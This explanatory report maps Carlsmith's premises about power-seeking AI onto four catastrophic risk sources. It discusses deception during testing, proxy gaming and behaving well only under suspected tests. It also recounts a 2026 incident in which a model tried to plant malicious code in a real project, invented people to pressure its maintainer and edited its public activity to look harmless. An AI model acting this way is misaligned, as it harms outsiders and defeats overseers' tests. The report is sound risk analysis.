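# How the four sources of catastrophic AI risk map onto the six premises about power-seeking AI

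## What do the four risk sources and the six premises each say?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing software, planning a campaign or designing a molecule. Since the 2010s, a growing number of researchers have argued that such systems could cause a catastrophe, meaning devastation for vast numbers of people. Some warn of an existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also qualify.

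Researchers disagree about how AI would cause a catastrophe. In one argument, AI systems escape human control and take power for themselves. Other arguments don't require such a system. For example, terrorists might use AI to design a pathogen, or two armies might give control of their weapons to software that starts a war by mistake.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out a single argument, in six premises, that power-seeking AI systems could permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into four sources: malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs.

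The two texts clearly overlap on power-seeking AI, but the overlap is harder to see elsewhere. An arms race between two countries could be a danger in its own right or one of the reasons Carlsmith's premises come true. If it is only a reason, his estimate already includes its danger, and adding a separate figure for arms races counts the same risk twice.

### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument covers the period up to 2070. He chose the date because many of his readers, or their children, can expect to live to see it, and the main reasoning does not depend on it. Every premise after the first is conditional, so the reader grants all the earlier ones before judging it. In order, and close to his wording:

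1. **Timelines.** It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems: AI systems with advanced capabilities that plan in pursuit of objectives and understand what power over people would let them do.
2. **Incentives.** There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. **Alignment difficulty.** It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy, at least superficially.
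4. **High-impact failures.** Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, because of problems with their objectives. "High-impact" here means more than $1 trillion of damage between them, in 2021 dollars.
5. **Disempowerment.** Some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
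6. **Catastrophe.** That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Most of the later comparison depends on the qualifying clauses. "Deployed" restricts premise 4 to systems in use, so a failure confined to a laboratory test does not satisfy it. "Unintended" refers to the designers' intentions, whatever they are. Carlsmith assumes that lying, stealing money, harming people and resisting a proper shutdown are generally unintended. "Because of problems with their objectives" rules out ordinary breakdowns and errors of judgement.

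He compares the trillion-dollar threshold with Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, the Chernobyl nuclear accident, which cost about $770 billion, and Covid-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. Premise 4 therefore describes roughly six times the damage of Katrina, which would be very bad but far short of losing control over everything. The phrase "in aggregate" in premise 5 means that no single system has to conquer the world, since many failures by many systems could add up to the same result.

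Under premise 2, firms could have strong incentives to build APS systems even if no customer wants a machine that understands power. It would be enough that the most efficient way of automating some valuable task produced one. Carlsmith illustrates this with a market for tables. If people pay well for tables, and the cheapest way to make one is out of flammable wood, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every buyer would be just as happy with a fireproof one.

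Carlsmith attached a credence, or subjective probability, to each premise. The right-hand column below multiplies them as the argument proceeds.

| Premise | Credence in 2021, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
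| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. He asks readers not to rely heavily on any of the numbers. When he tried low-end and high-end values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent.

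Carlsmith lists several known weaknesses of arguments with many premises. People may fail to properly imagine a world in which the earlier premises are true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that every extra premise lowers the total. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This agreement is weak reassurance because he had tried to make the two sets of numbers consistent.

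He also describes the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. For instance, a system too limited to count as APS might seek power anyway, or somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like these. He leaves out any scenario that does not centre on misaligned power-seeking, and names two kinds: AI that empowers the wrong people, and AI whose objectives go wrong without any pursuit of power but still lead to existential catastrophe.

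### What makes a system APS, and what makes its behaviour misaligned

APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system has advanced capabilities, in Carlsmith's sense, if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. This standard is easier to meet than "human-level AI", because the system may be poor at everything else, and a group of smaller systems working together can meet it.

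Planning means making and carrying out plans, using a model of the world, to reach objectives. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, meets this condition, but a thermostat does not. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request also doesn't meet it if it does not use the plan to choose its own actions. A strategically aware system has a model of the world good enough to work out, about as well as a person could, what it could do with more computing power or what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo is not strategically aware because it models only the game of Go.

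Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that a system's designers did not intend and that comes from problems with its objectives. Carlsmith distinguishes it from incompetence with the example of an AI system that trades on the stock market and loses money because it misjudges whether a share will rise or fall. The designers did not intend the loss, but the behaviour was not misaligned, because the system was trying to make money, as they wanted.

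His other example is an AI system in charge of an electricity grid. Its designers intend it to supply towns A and B, but a problem with its objectives leads it to send electricity only to town A during certain storms. This behaviour is misaligned because the system is competently pursuing the wrong thing, and it may do a lot of harm in town B. But the system has not tried to gain power over anyone or to keep the power it has.

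The grid system would be engaging in misaligned power-seeking if it broke into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or if it resisted the engineers who came to take it off the grid. Misaligned power-seeking means active efforts by an AI to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. Carlsmith expects misaligned behaviour in APS systems to often lead to power-seeking, since power helps with almost any objective. He sets other AI harms aside because he thinks people could more easily notice and stop them.

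The line between a faulty objective and some other fault is not always sharp. Carlsmith says he has no rigorous account of it and relies on the intuitive distinction. Intuition is good enough for the trader and grid examples because we are given what each system was trying to do. Someone investigating a real failure would first have to find out what the system was trying to do.

### The four sources

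Hendrycks and colleagues wrote for a wide audience and took on a broader task. As is usual in risk management, they ask what could go wrong, and they include outcomes that vary widely in likelihood, some of which are mutually exclusive. They classify the four sources by type of cause: intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal. They cite a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for this division.

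Malicious use, the intentional cause, covers people who use AI to do large-scale harm or to entrench their own power. The hazards are bioterrorism aided by AI that can design pathogens; the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents, which act on their own towards open-ended goals; personalised disinformation and propaganda; and censorship and surveillance, which could help a government or a small group concentrate power, perhaps irreversibly.

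The AI race is the environmental or structural cause. Competition presses countries and companies to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to AI, although the result is in no one's interest. The military hazards are lethal autonomous weapons (which find, select and kill targets without a human decision), cyberwarfare, and automated warfare that could escalate before people have time to step in. Companies may put profit before safety and replace human labour with AI, which could bring mass unemployment and a growing dependence on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues add a slower process they compare to natural selection, in which competition among AI systems favours those with selfish traits.

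Organizational risks, the accidental cause, arise from the complexity of AI systems and the organisations that develop them. Chernobyl and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle are the precedents. A company might leak a dangerous system by accident or have it stolen. A bug might drastically change a system's behaviour, or researchers might train a system to be harmful to study it and find it more harmful than they expected. Such events may stem from a weak safety culture, too little safety research, managers who suppress internal warnings, or "safetywashing", which means overstating how much a company does for safety.

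Rogue AIs, the internal cause, are systems that pursue goals against human interests and that people cannot steer. In proxy gaming, a system exploits a measurable stand-in for the intended goal. For example, a program in a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the course. Goal drift is a change in a system's goals over time. The other two hazards are power-seeking and deception, in which a system appears to be under control when it is not. The discussion of power-seeking draws heavily on Carlsmith's shorter version of his report, prepared for an Oxford University Press volume.

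The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit where all three authors worked, uses the same four categories in a shorter web version, and Hendrycks keeps them in his later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*.

### A list of causes and a chain of conditions

The four sources and the six premises can't be paired off, because they sort different things. The sources are like a fire service's list of causes, such as arson, bad wiring and carelessness. The premises are like an engineer's account of how one kind of fire develops, from ignition to the failure of the sprinklers. No stage in that account corresponds to arson, and a failed sprinkler makes every fire worse, however it began.

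The four sources are causes of catastrophe, as arson and faulty wiring are causes of fire. Hendrycks and colleagues say the sources "warrant intervention" and propose remedies for each, such as biosecurity and legal liability for malicious use, and safety regulation and international coordination for the race. Any one source might be enough to cause a catastrophe. One source can also worsen another. In one of their illustrations, a race leads a company to cut spending on information security, someone leaks one of its AI systems, and people who want to do harm obtain it.

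The six premises are stages, and the argument fails unless all of them hold, which is why Carlsmith multiplies his credences. He explicitly leaves aside what anyone could do to lower the risk. The hazards in the 2023 paper also cover a wider range of outcomes, from catastrophes that humanity would survive to those from which it could not recover, whereas the premises trace a single path to existential catastrophe. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would fall within the scope of the 2023 paper but would not, by itself, confirm Carlsmith's conclusion.

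At least one earlier paper has matched one account of AI risk to another. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, Hadshar (2023) broke the power-seeking argument into her own claims and matched them to Carlsmith's premises in an appendix table. Premise 1 corresponds to four claims, about timelines, capabilities, goal-directedness and situational awareness. Premise 3 corresponds to a claim that some capable systems will develop goals misaligned with human goals, and to two ways this could happen. Premises 4, 5 and 6 have one counterpart each, and premise 2, on incentives, has none.

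Hadshar states the same argument as Carlsmith, but she notes that her claims are closely related to the premises rather than identical, so a table that pairs them can hide differences in content. Carlsmith's premise 3 is about the relative difficulty of two engineering tasks, while her version is a prediction that misaligned systems will exist. Her power-seeking claim has no trillion-dollar threshold and does not mention deployment. She uses "situational awareness" to mean that a system knows it is an AI and can tell training from deployment, while Carlsmith uses "strategic awareness" to mean an understanding of what power makes possible.

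Her table also covers only the power-seeking argument. She treats misuse and loss of control as separate pathways to existential catastrophe, places misaligned power-seeking within loss of control, and refers readers to the 2023 paper for misuse. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two influential arguments for catastrophic risk, the first of which they call the Problem of Power-Seeking. The mapping of the four sources onto the six premises is this report's own analysis of the two texts, and neither Carlsmith nor Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it.

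### The test

The test takes one hazard at a time, since a whole source is too mixed to classify, and puts two questions to it.

**Does the hazard raise the probability of a premise, given the earlier ones?** If so, it is a *contributing cause*. The arithmetic is simple. Because the total is a product, a hazard that raises one factor and leaves the others alone raises the total in the same proportion. Suppose some hazard lifted premise 4 from Carlsmith's 65 percent to 80 percent. His 5.1 percent would become 6.3 percent. (The 80 is invented for the example.)

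Because each premise is judged given the earlier ones, a change that makes an early premise more likely need not make a later one more likely. If the price of computer chips fell by nine tenths, for example, more organisations could afford APS systems, which would make premise 1 more likely. But premise 4 already assumes that people can afford to build APS systems, have strong incentives to do so and find alignment hard. Cheaper chips would make premise 4 more likely only if they raised the chance of high-impact failures even under those assumptions, perhaps because less careful organisations would deploy the systems.

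A hazard can also make a premise less likely. Carlsmith expects that serious, visible failures would lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, and he notes that nuclear accidents contributed to a decline in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. An AI accident might therefore make disempowerment less likely, even if the conditions that caused it had made high-impact failures more likely. Because a hazard that makes one premise more likely may not raise the overall probability, its effect on each premise needs to be assessed separately.

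A hazard is a *separate route* if it can still cause a catastrophe when premise 4 is false. If premise 4 is false, no deployed APS system ever seeks power in an unintended and high-impact way because of problems with its objectives. Premises 5 and 6 then do not apply, since both concern that power-seeking.

Premise 4 is the right one to remove because it is where power-seeking first does serious harm. The first three premises only set the conditions for power-seeking, and Carlsmith's own examples show that some of it could happen without them. Removing premise 5 instead would leave power-seeking systems that had already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage, and it would be hard to rule out their involvement in any catastrophe.

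A system too weak to count as APS, or one that escaped before anyone deployed it, could seek power and do great harm even if premise 4, read literally, were false. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases of this sort, which are too close to his argument to treat as independent of it. A hazard therefore counts as a separate route to catastrophe only if the catastrophe doesn't require misaligned power-seeking.

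The two answers together give four possible results:

| Raises a premise? | Can cause a catastrophe with premise 4 false? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Contributing cause, absorbed |
| Yes | Yes | Contributing cause and separate route |
| No | Yes | Separate route only |
| No | No | Neither |

A hazard is *absorbed* when it affects the risk only by changing the probability of one or more premises. The cheap chips are absorbed because they make premise 1 more likely but don't devastate anyone by themselves. The grid that leaves town B without power is neither a contributing cause nor a separate route, because it doesn't obviously make any premise more likely and its harm is local. But if a system with the same faulty objective ran a whole continent's grid and caused a winter outage that lasted for weeks, it could kill millions of people without ever seeking power, and that would be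 a separate route.

The second question is about what a hazard *can* do, so a hazard may qualify as a separate route even if it is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The question also covers catastrophes that are not existential, such as millions of deaths on one continent, from which humanity as a whole could recover. Whether any separate route could lead to a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover is a different question.

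Carlsmith's estimate includes absorbed hazards but not separate routes to catastrophe. His 65 percent for premise 4, for example, already reflects his pessimism about international coordination and his expectation that less responsible actors would use APS systems despite the danger. A critic who thinks he has underrated an absorbed hazard should raise the credence for the premise it affects and multiply the six credences again. The probability of a catastrophe by a separate route, without misaligned power-seeking, must be added to his final 5 percent, which excludes it.

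## How much of the rogue AI category do the premises cover?

The two texts overlap most on rogue AIs, since power-seeking, one of the four hazards in that category, is the subject of Carlsmith's whole argument. The six premises also cover almost all of the risk from deception. Proxy gaming and goal drift make some of the premises more likely, but either could also lead a system that never sought power to cause a catastrophe.

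### Three premises and six

In their discussion of power-seeking, Hendrycks and colleagues condense Carlsmith's argument into three premises. (They are not the three premises Carlsmith used to check his own arithmetic.)

| Carlsmith | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | No counterpart |
| 2. Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build powerful AI agents. |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | Perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, which may still look attractive to deploy, partly because of competitive pressure. |
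| 4. High-impact failures | Some imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans. |
| 5. Disempowerment | No separate premise |
| 6. Catastrophe | No separate premise |

Losing the timelines premise matters least. Hendrycks and colleagues write about present systems and those likely to exist in the near future, so they assume people can build the agents.

The short version also drops the trillion-dollar threshold in Carlsmith's premise 4, which is a bigger loss. An agent that tricked one employee into giving it a password would satisfy the short version's third premise but fall far short of that threshold. The short version also has no premise about such failures growing until they disempower everyone, a step to which Carlsmith gave a probability of only 40 percent.

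By Carlsmith's estimates, premises 2, 3 and 4 multiply to about 21 percent, while all six multiply to about 5 percent. Someone who took those three premises for the whole argument, and accepted his probability for each, would overestimate the risk about fourfold. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" gives no probabilities, and its shorter version of the argument is enough to show what could go wrong, but it can't replace the six premises in an estimate of the risk.

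They also add competitive pressure as a reason to deploy agents that nobody fully controls. Carlsmith discusses competition at length as a reason to believe his premises, but he doesn't include it in the premises themselves. Adding it brings the AI race into the argument about rogue AIs.

"Imperfectly controlled" is also broader than Carlsmith's wording. An agent with a faulty sensor is imperfectly controlled, but its objectives may be fine.

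### Proxy gaming

Proxy gaming supports premise 3 because it shows how easily designers reward something other than what they want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a critique of the power-seeking argument, describes a simple case. Researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

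Current models do something similar. In July 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that every model it analyzed tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests at least some of the time. More capable models were neither clearly better nor clearly worse. AISI's explanation is that the details of training affect cheating more than raw capability does. This gives premise 3 some support, since developers evidently cannot expect the problem to disappear as models improve. It also suggests that some training methods work better than others, so developers may be able to reduce the difficulty.

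None of this is enough to establish premise 4. The agent with the bucket gained no power over anyone, and a model that finds a shortcut to a test answer doesn't necessarily gain any either. Proxy gaming supports premise 4 only when more power would raise the score and the system can work that out.

A flawed objective could also do enormous harm without power-seeking, as in the previous section's example of the continental electricity grid. Proxy gaming is therefore both a contributing cause of power-seeking and a separate route to such harm.

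### Goal drift

Hendrycks and colleagues compare goal drift to the way people acquire and lose goals during their lives. An AI system might begin with acceptable goals and end up with others as it adapts to new surroundings. For example, it might start to value for its own sake something it first pursued as a means, as some people do with money.

Where this fits among the premises depends on Carlsmith's distinction between the inputs a system receives and direct changes to its weights, the numbers that developers adjust in training and that determine how the system responds. Premises 3 and 4 are about inputs. If a system behaves well for a year and then seeks power in response to an unusual request, that request is a bad input, and the premises apply as written.

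Some apparent drift comes from goals the AI already had. Thorstad cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers moved it to a setting with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Its weights had not changed. It had learned to value keys as well as chests during training, but this became apparent only in the new setting. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

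Drift from further training is harder to fit into the premises. Suppose a company deploys a system that would not seek power on any input, then retrains it every night on the day's work. After six months the weights are different, and the earlier assurance no longer holds. The simplest way to preserve the argument is to count each retrained version as a newly deployed system, so that premise 4 covers it. The developer's task under premise 3 then becomes harder, because it has to get the objectives right again after every update.

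Goal drift makes both premises more likely. Like proxy gaming, it is also a separate route to catastrophe, because the new goal might be disastrous without giving the system any reason to seek power.

### Deception

Premise 3 requires that a misaligned system look attractive to deploy. This is puzzling at first, because a company has good reason to avoid a product that might harm its customers, and it can test the product before selling it.

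Deception is one way a misaligned system could come to be deployed. A system that understands its situation could work out that its developers will retrain it or keep it off the market if it shows its real objectives in testing. It would then serve those objectives better by behaving well until it is in use. Its test results would look like those of an aligned system, and the company would deploy it in good faith. After deployment, continued deception could delay the recalls and repairs that might otherwise stop small failures from becoming large ones. Deception thus raises the probability of premise 4 and probably of premise 5.

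Deception does not seem to be a separate route to catastrophe, because a deceptive system must have something to conceal. If that is a plan to gain power, premise 4 covers the harm. If the system is hiding that it games a proxy, any catastrophe that doesn't involve power-seeking counts as proxy gaming.

### Control that people hand over

The disempowerment premise is an awkward fit for cases where people give up control before any AI misbehaves. Over twenty years, a government might hand the running of its tax office, its power stations and much of its army to AI systems because they do the work better. If the systems then began to act against the public's interests, they would already have power without having sought it.

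Whether the premises apply depends on what happens next. Misaligned power-seeking includes efforts to keep power as well as to gain it. If officials try to take back the power stations and the systems stop them, the case fits premises 4 and 5, even though the struggle comes at the end. But if nobody tries, perhaps because nobody remembers how to run a power station, people have lost control without any AI seeking power. This separate route belongs with the automation that an AI race encourages.

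### From a bad objective to a search for power

The usual reason to think a system with a bad objective might seek power is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find some of the same means useful. A system that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to win at chess could both use more computing power, and neither can succeed if someone switches it off. Carlsmith relies on this idea when he expects misaligned APS systems to seek power.

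He thinks AI differs from other dangerous technologies because a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but does not actively resist cleanup.

Thorstad argues that the idea combines three claims of very different strength. The weakest, which he calls Goal Realization, is that power would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he argues that it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks Carlsmith's argument needs the strongest claim, while the usual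 evidence supports only the weakest.

Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. The best-known attempt is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state s is, roughly, how well the agent can expect to do from there:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward from the best possible course of action starting in s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. They subtract R(s), the reward for s itself, because power concerns the future. E averages over the rewards the agent might have, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. They then prove that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of rearranging the rewards, and that actions which keep options open tend to be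 best.

A small example shows why. Suppose an agent can either shut itself down or stay on and settle in one of two rooms. Each of the three outcomes has a different reward, and the agent chooses the outcome with the highest. The rewards can be assigned in six ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them and a room does in the other four, so the agent stays on in most cases. With 99 rooms, shutdown would have the highest reward in only 1 percent of cases.

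Thorstad's most serious objection is that we can learn little about what a real agent is likely to want by counting arrangements of rewards. Suppose a man can help an old woman across the street or rob her, and he strongly prefers to help. If the values he places on the two acts were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder were also options, most arrangements of the values would favour a crime. He would be no more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing and not from a random draw among the possible arrangements. Developers do not pick an AI system's values at random either.

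He makes the same point with a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. With a thousand such states in the example above, counting states predicts that the agent would enter the network about 91 percent of the time. If this method were reliable, we could make AI safe by adding more of these harmless states. If we doubt the method here, we have no better reason to trust what it predicts about shutdown.

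This seems right as a criticism of the theorem. A later theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which Thorstad cites but does not discuss separately, partly answers it. They consider only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and show that under simplifying assumptions such an agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But they must still assume something about which of those goals training tends to produce, which is the point in dispute.

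The best reply is that Carlsmith's premises require less than Thorstad supposes. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about "a wide range of intelligent agents", but premise 4 requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power and cause a trillion dollars of damage. If companies deploy millions of agents, a small fraction could be enough. Premise 5 also doesn't require any single system to want control over humanity. Support for premise 3 comes largely from proxy gaming, misgeneralisation and the difficulty of seeing what a model has learned, none of which depends on counting rewards.

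But if only a few systems seek power, and most of those seek only a little, people and well-behaved systems have a better chance of containing them, which makes premise 5 less likely. Thorstad's objection should therefore lower the probability of disempowerment for anyone who had relied on the theorems, but it does not refute premise 4.

Thorstad also doubts that language models will be misaligned badly enough to matter, since they understand human morality well. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would consider giving everyone alive tumours to speed up research. The model said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model knows what people would want. Whether a model acts on that knowledge during a difficult task is a separate question, on which a recent incident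 offers some evidence.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 AISI was testing how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

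In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the company called the behaviour severe.

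Premise 4 has several clauses, and the incident meets only some of them.

| Clause | Does the incident meet it? |
|---|---|
| Deployed | No. This was a test, in a configuration that is not on sale. |
| APS system | In part. The model planned over many steps, but the incident does not settle whether it outperforms the best humans. |
| Seeks power | Yes, on a small scale. |
| Unintended | Yes. AISI had not sanctioned the actions. |
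| High-impact | No. The threshold is a trillion dollars of damage. |
| Because of problems with its objectives | Probably. |

The first "no" is less reassuring than it looks, because the test was not sealed off from the outside world and the model tried to deceive real people. AISI also warns that harm may come from capable agents in internal research settings, where they are not strictly "deployed".

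The power-seeking clause applies because the model tried to gain influence over a stranger and access to other people's computers in order to finish the challenge, much as Carlsmith's grid system might break into other computers to serve town A. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It did not try to break out of its test environment or attack AISI's own systems, but its behavior still fits the pattern that instrumental convergence predicts, on a very modest scale.

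The clause about objectives is the hardest to judge. AISI (2026) describes the incident as an alignment failure, and defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended". Carlsmith's definition of misalignment is narrower because it excludes errors of judgement. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it was simply mistaken about this, it resembles Carlsmith's example of a stock-market trader that has the right goal but a false belief.

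Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on partway through the task, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access and, in parallel, asked it directly about the attack. With about four pieces of evidence added, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With sixteen, it still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

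A false belief alone does not explain this. Järviniemi and colleagues also looked for clearly invalid arguments in the model's answers about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. If so, the model gave too much weight to completing the task and too little to the people in the way, which is a problem with its objectives in Carlsmith's sense. Their evidence is indirect, because it depends on what the model writes about itself and they lacked information about its training.

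The setup also contributed. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe it had to go beyond its intended limits to solve the challenge, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But AISI notes that the model behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed.

These results weaken Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's answer. Six of the seven models in the replayed incident, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depended on how Järviniemi and colleagues worded the question, but a model's good answer about tumours is not enough to show what it would do. Thorstad's larger point still holds, because an attack on one software project is far from disempowering humanity, and nothing in the incident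 suggests that the model was seeking more power than the task seemed to require.

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 similar simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of its runs, compared with 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, two later Anthropic models. But the later models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of its runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement is real. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass its tests and look safe to deploy, even if it had never set out to deceive anyone.

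## Which premises does the AI race act through?

When a company finds a dangerous fault in a model, whether it keeps the model off the market depends partly on what its rivals are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this pressure as a separate source of risk, and they write that failing to stop AI races "would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe". None of Carlsmith's six premises is about competition, but he uses it in his reasons for believing several of them. The two positions are compatible, because a race can be the main reason companies deploy the power-seeking systems that disempower people.

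Competition makes premises 2, 3, 4 and 5 more likely. It has little effect on premise 1, which concerns only whether people can build APS systems by 2070. A race might make these systems possible several years sooner, but losing those years matters more for the later premises, because developers need the time for safety work. Premise 6 is about the value of a future without human control, and competition has no obvious bearing on it.

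### Stronger incentives to build

Carlsmith gives premise 2 a 20 percent chance of being false, mainly because planning and strategic awareness may be less useful than they seem. Collections of narrow systems might do most of the valuable work instead. An AI race would not make planning useful for tasks that don't need it.

Competition makes a small advantage matter more. Suppose a planning system runs a delivery network 5 percent more cheaply than a safer set of narrow tools. A monopolist could afford to choose the safer tools, but a company with three rivals and thin margins might lose its customers if it did.

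Competition also makes human checks a greater disadvantage. Carlsmith points out that people could do some steps in an otherwise automated process, which would reduce the need for fully automated APS systems. But he expects pressure to remove those people as AI gets faster, because they would slow the process down. That pressure is strongest when a rival has already removed people from its own process.

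### Less time and money for alignment

Premise 3 compares the difficulty of two engineering tasks. A race affects how much of the harder task people have finished by the time they can do the easier one, though it does not change the underlying science. Carlsmith notes that developers do not need to understand how a model works internally to train a bigger one, or probably to sell it. A company in a hurry can therefore leave that research unfinished and still have a product.

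Hendrycks and colleagues describe how the shortage of time can make itself worse. A research team under pressure, with weak safety practices, mistakes a general improvement in capabilities for an improvement in safety. Its work then speeds up development, which leaves less time to learn how to control the resulting systems and puts more pressure on everyone else.

A race can also make a good safety method unusable. One way to make an APS system safer is to keep it specialised, so that it can design vaccines but cannot break into computers or run a political campaign. Carlsmith thinks this could help but warns that methods that rely on limiting capabilities may become obsolete as the leading systems advance. A company that must match the leaders cannot use a method that works only on weaker models.

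Competition also affects the other half of the comparison, the easier task of building a misaligned system that still looks attractive to deploy. How attractive a system looks depends on the alternatives. Carlsmith lists "dysfunctional competitive dynamics" among the reasons developers might knowingly accept a system that could seek power. If a race lowers the standard a product has to meet, more misaligned systems will meet it, even if alignment is no harder than before.

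### Deployment despite known danger

Carlsmith begins his discussion of deployment with a reason for optimism. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we would expect people to stop flying, not to keep dying in crashes. A house-cleaning robot that killed cats would not sell well either. He adds that safety failures are expensive, citing Boeing's 737 MAX crashes, which led to about $20 billion in direct costs and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

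Hendrycks and colleagues use the same aircraft to make the opposite point. Boeing was hurrying to compete with Airbus, its testing and pilot training were inadequate, and 346 people died in crashes. Both points seem right. The cost of the crashes gave Boeing a strong reason to be careful, but it could influence the company's decisions only to the extent that managers expected them.

Carlsmith separates what decision-makers believe about a system from what they stand to gain or lose. Their beliefs depend on how thoroughly they test it, how closely the tests resemble real use, and whether the system deceives them. The possible gains include profit, power, prestige and the good the system might do, such as curing diseases. They must weigh these gains against legal costs, damage to their reputation, and harm to themselves and others.

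Two of the motives on his list, keeping up with a competitor and stopping someone else from deploying first, exist only because of rivals. The second can lead even a conscientious developer to release a system that fails its own safety standards, if it believes a rival is more careless and thinks that deploying first makes the world safer. If the rival thinks the same way, both release unsafe systems.

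A company can also get some of the gains even if the system is misaligned. It might earn a great deal before the system starts seeking power, expect to contain any power-seeking, or think it will happen only on rare inputs. A company can take this risk without being indifferent to disaster.

Carlsmith illustrates the temptation with a thought experiment about genetically engineered chimpanzees, much cleverer than people, that live in a laboratory. They will design vaccines or military strategies in return for food and entertainment, but would seize power if that got them more of both. During a pandemic, the pressure to use them would be intense. Politicians and generals who refused their help would start to lose to those who accepted it. Each new use would give the chimpanzees more influence over the outside world, even if everyone involved knew they might seize power.

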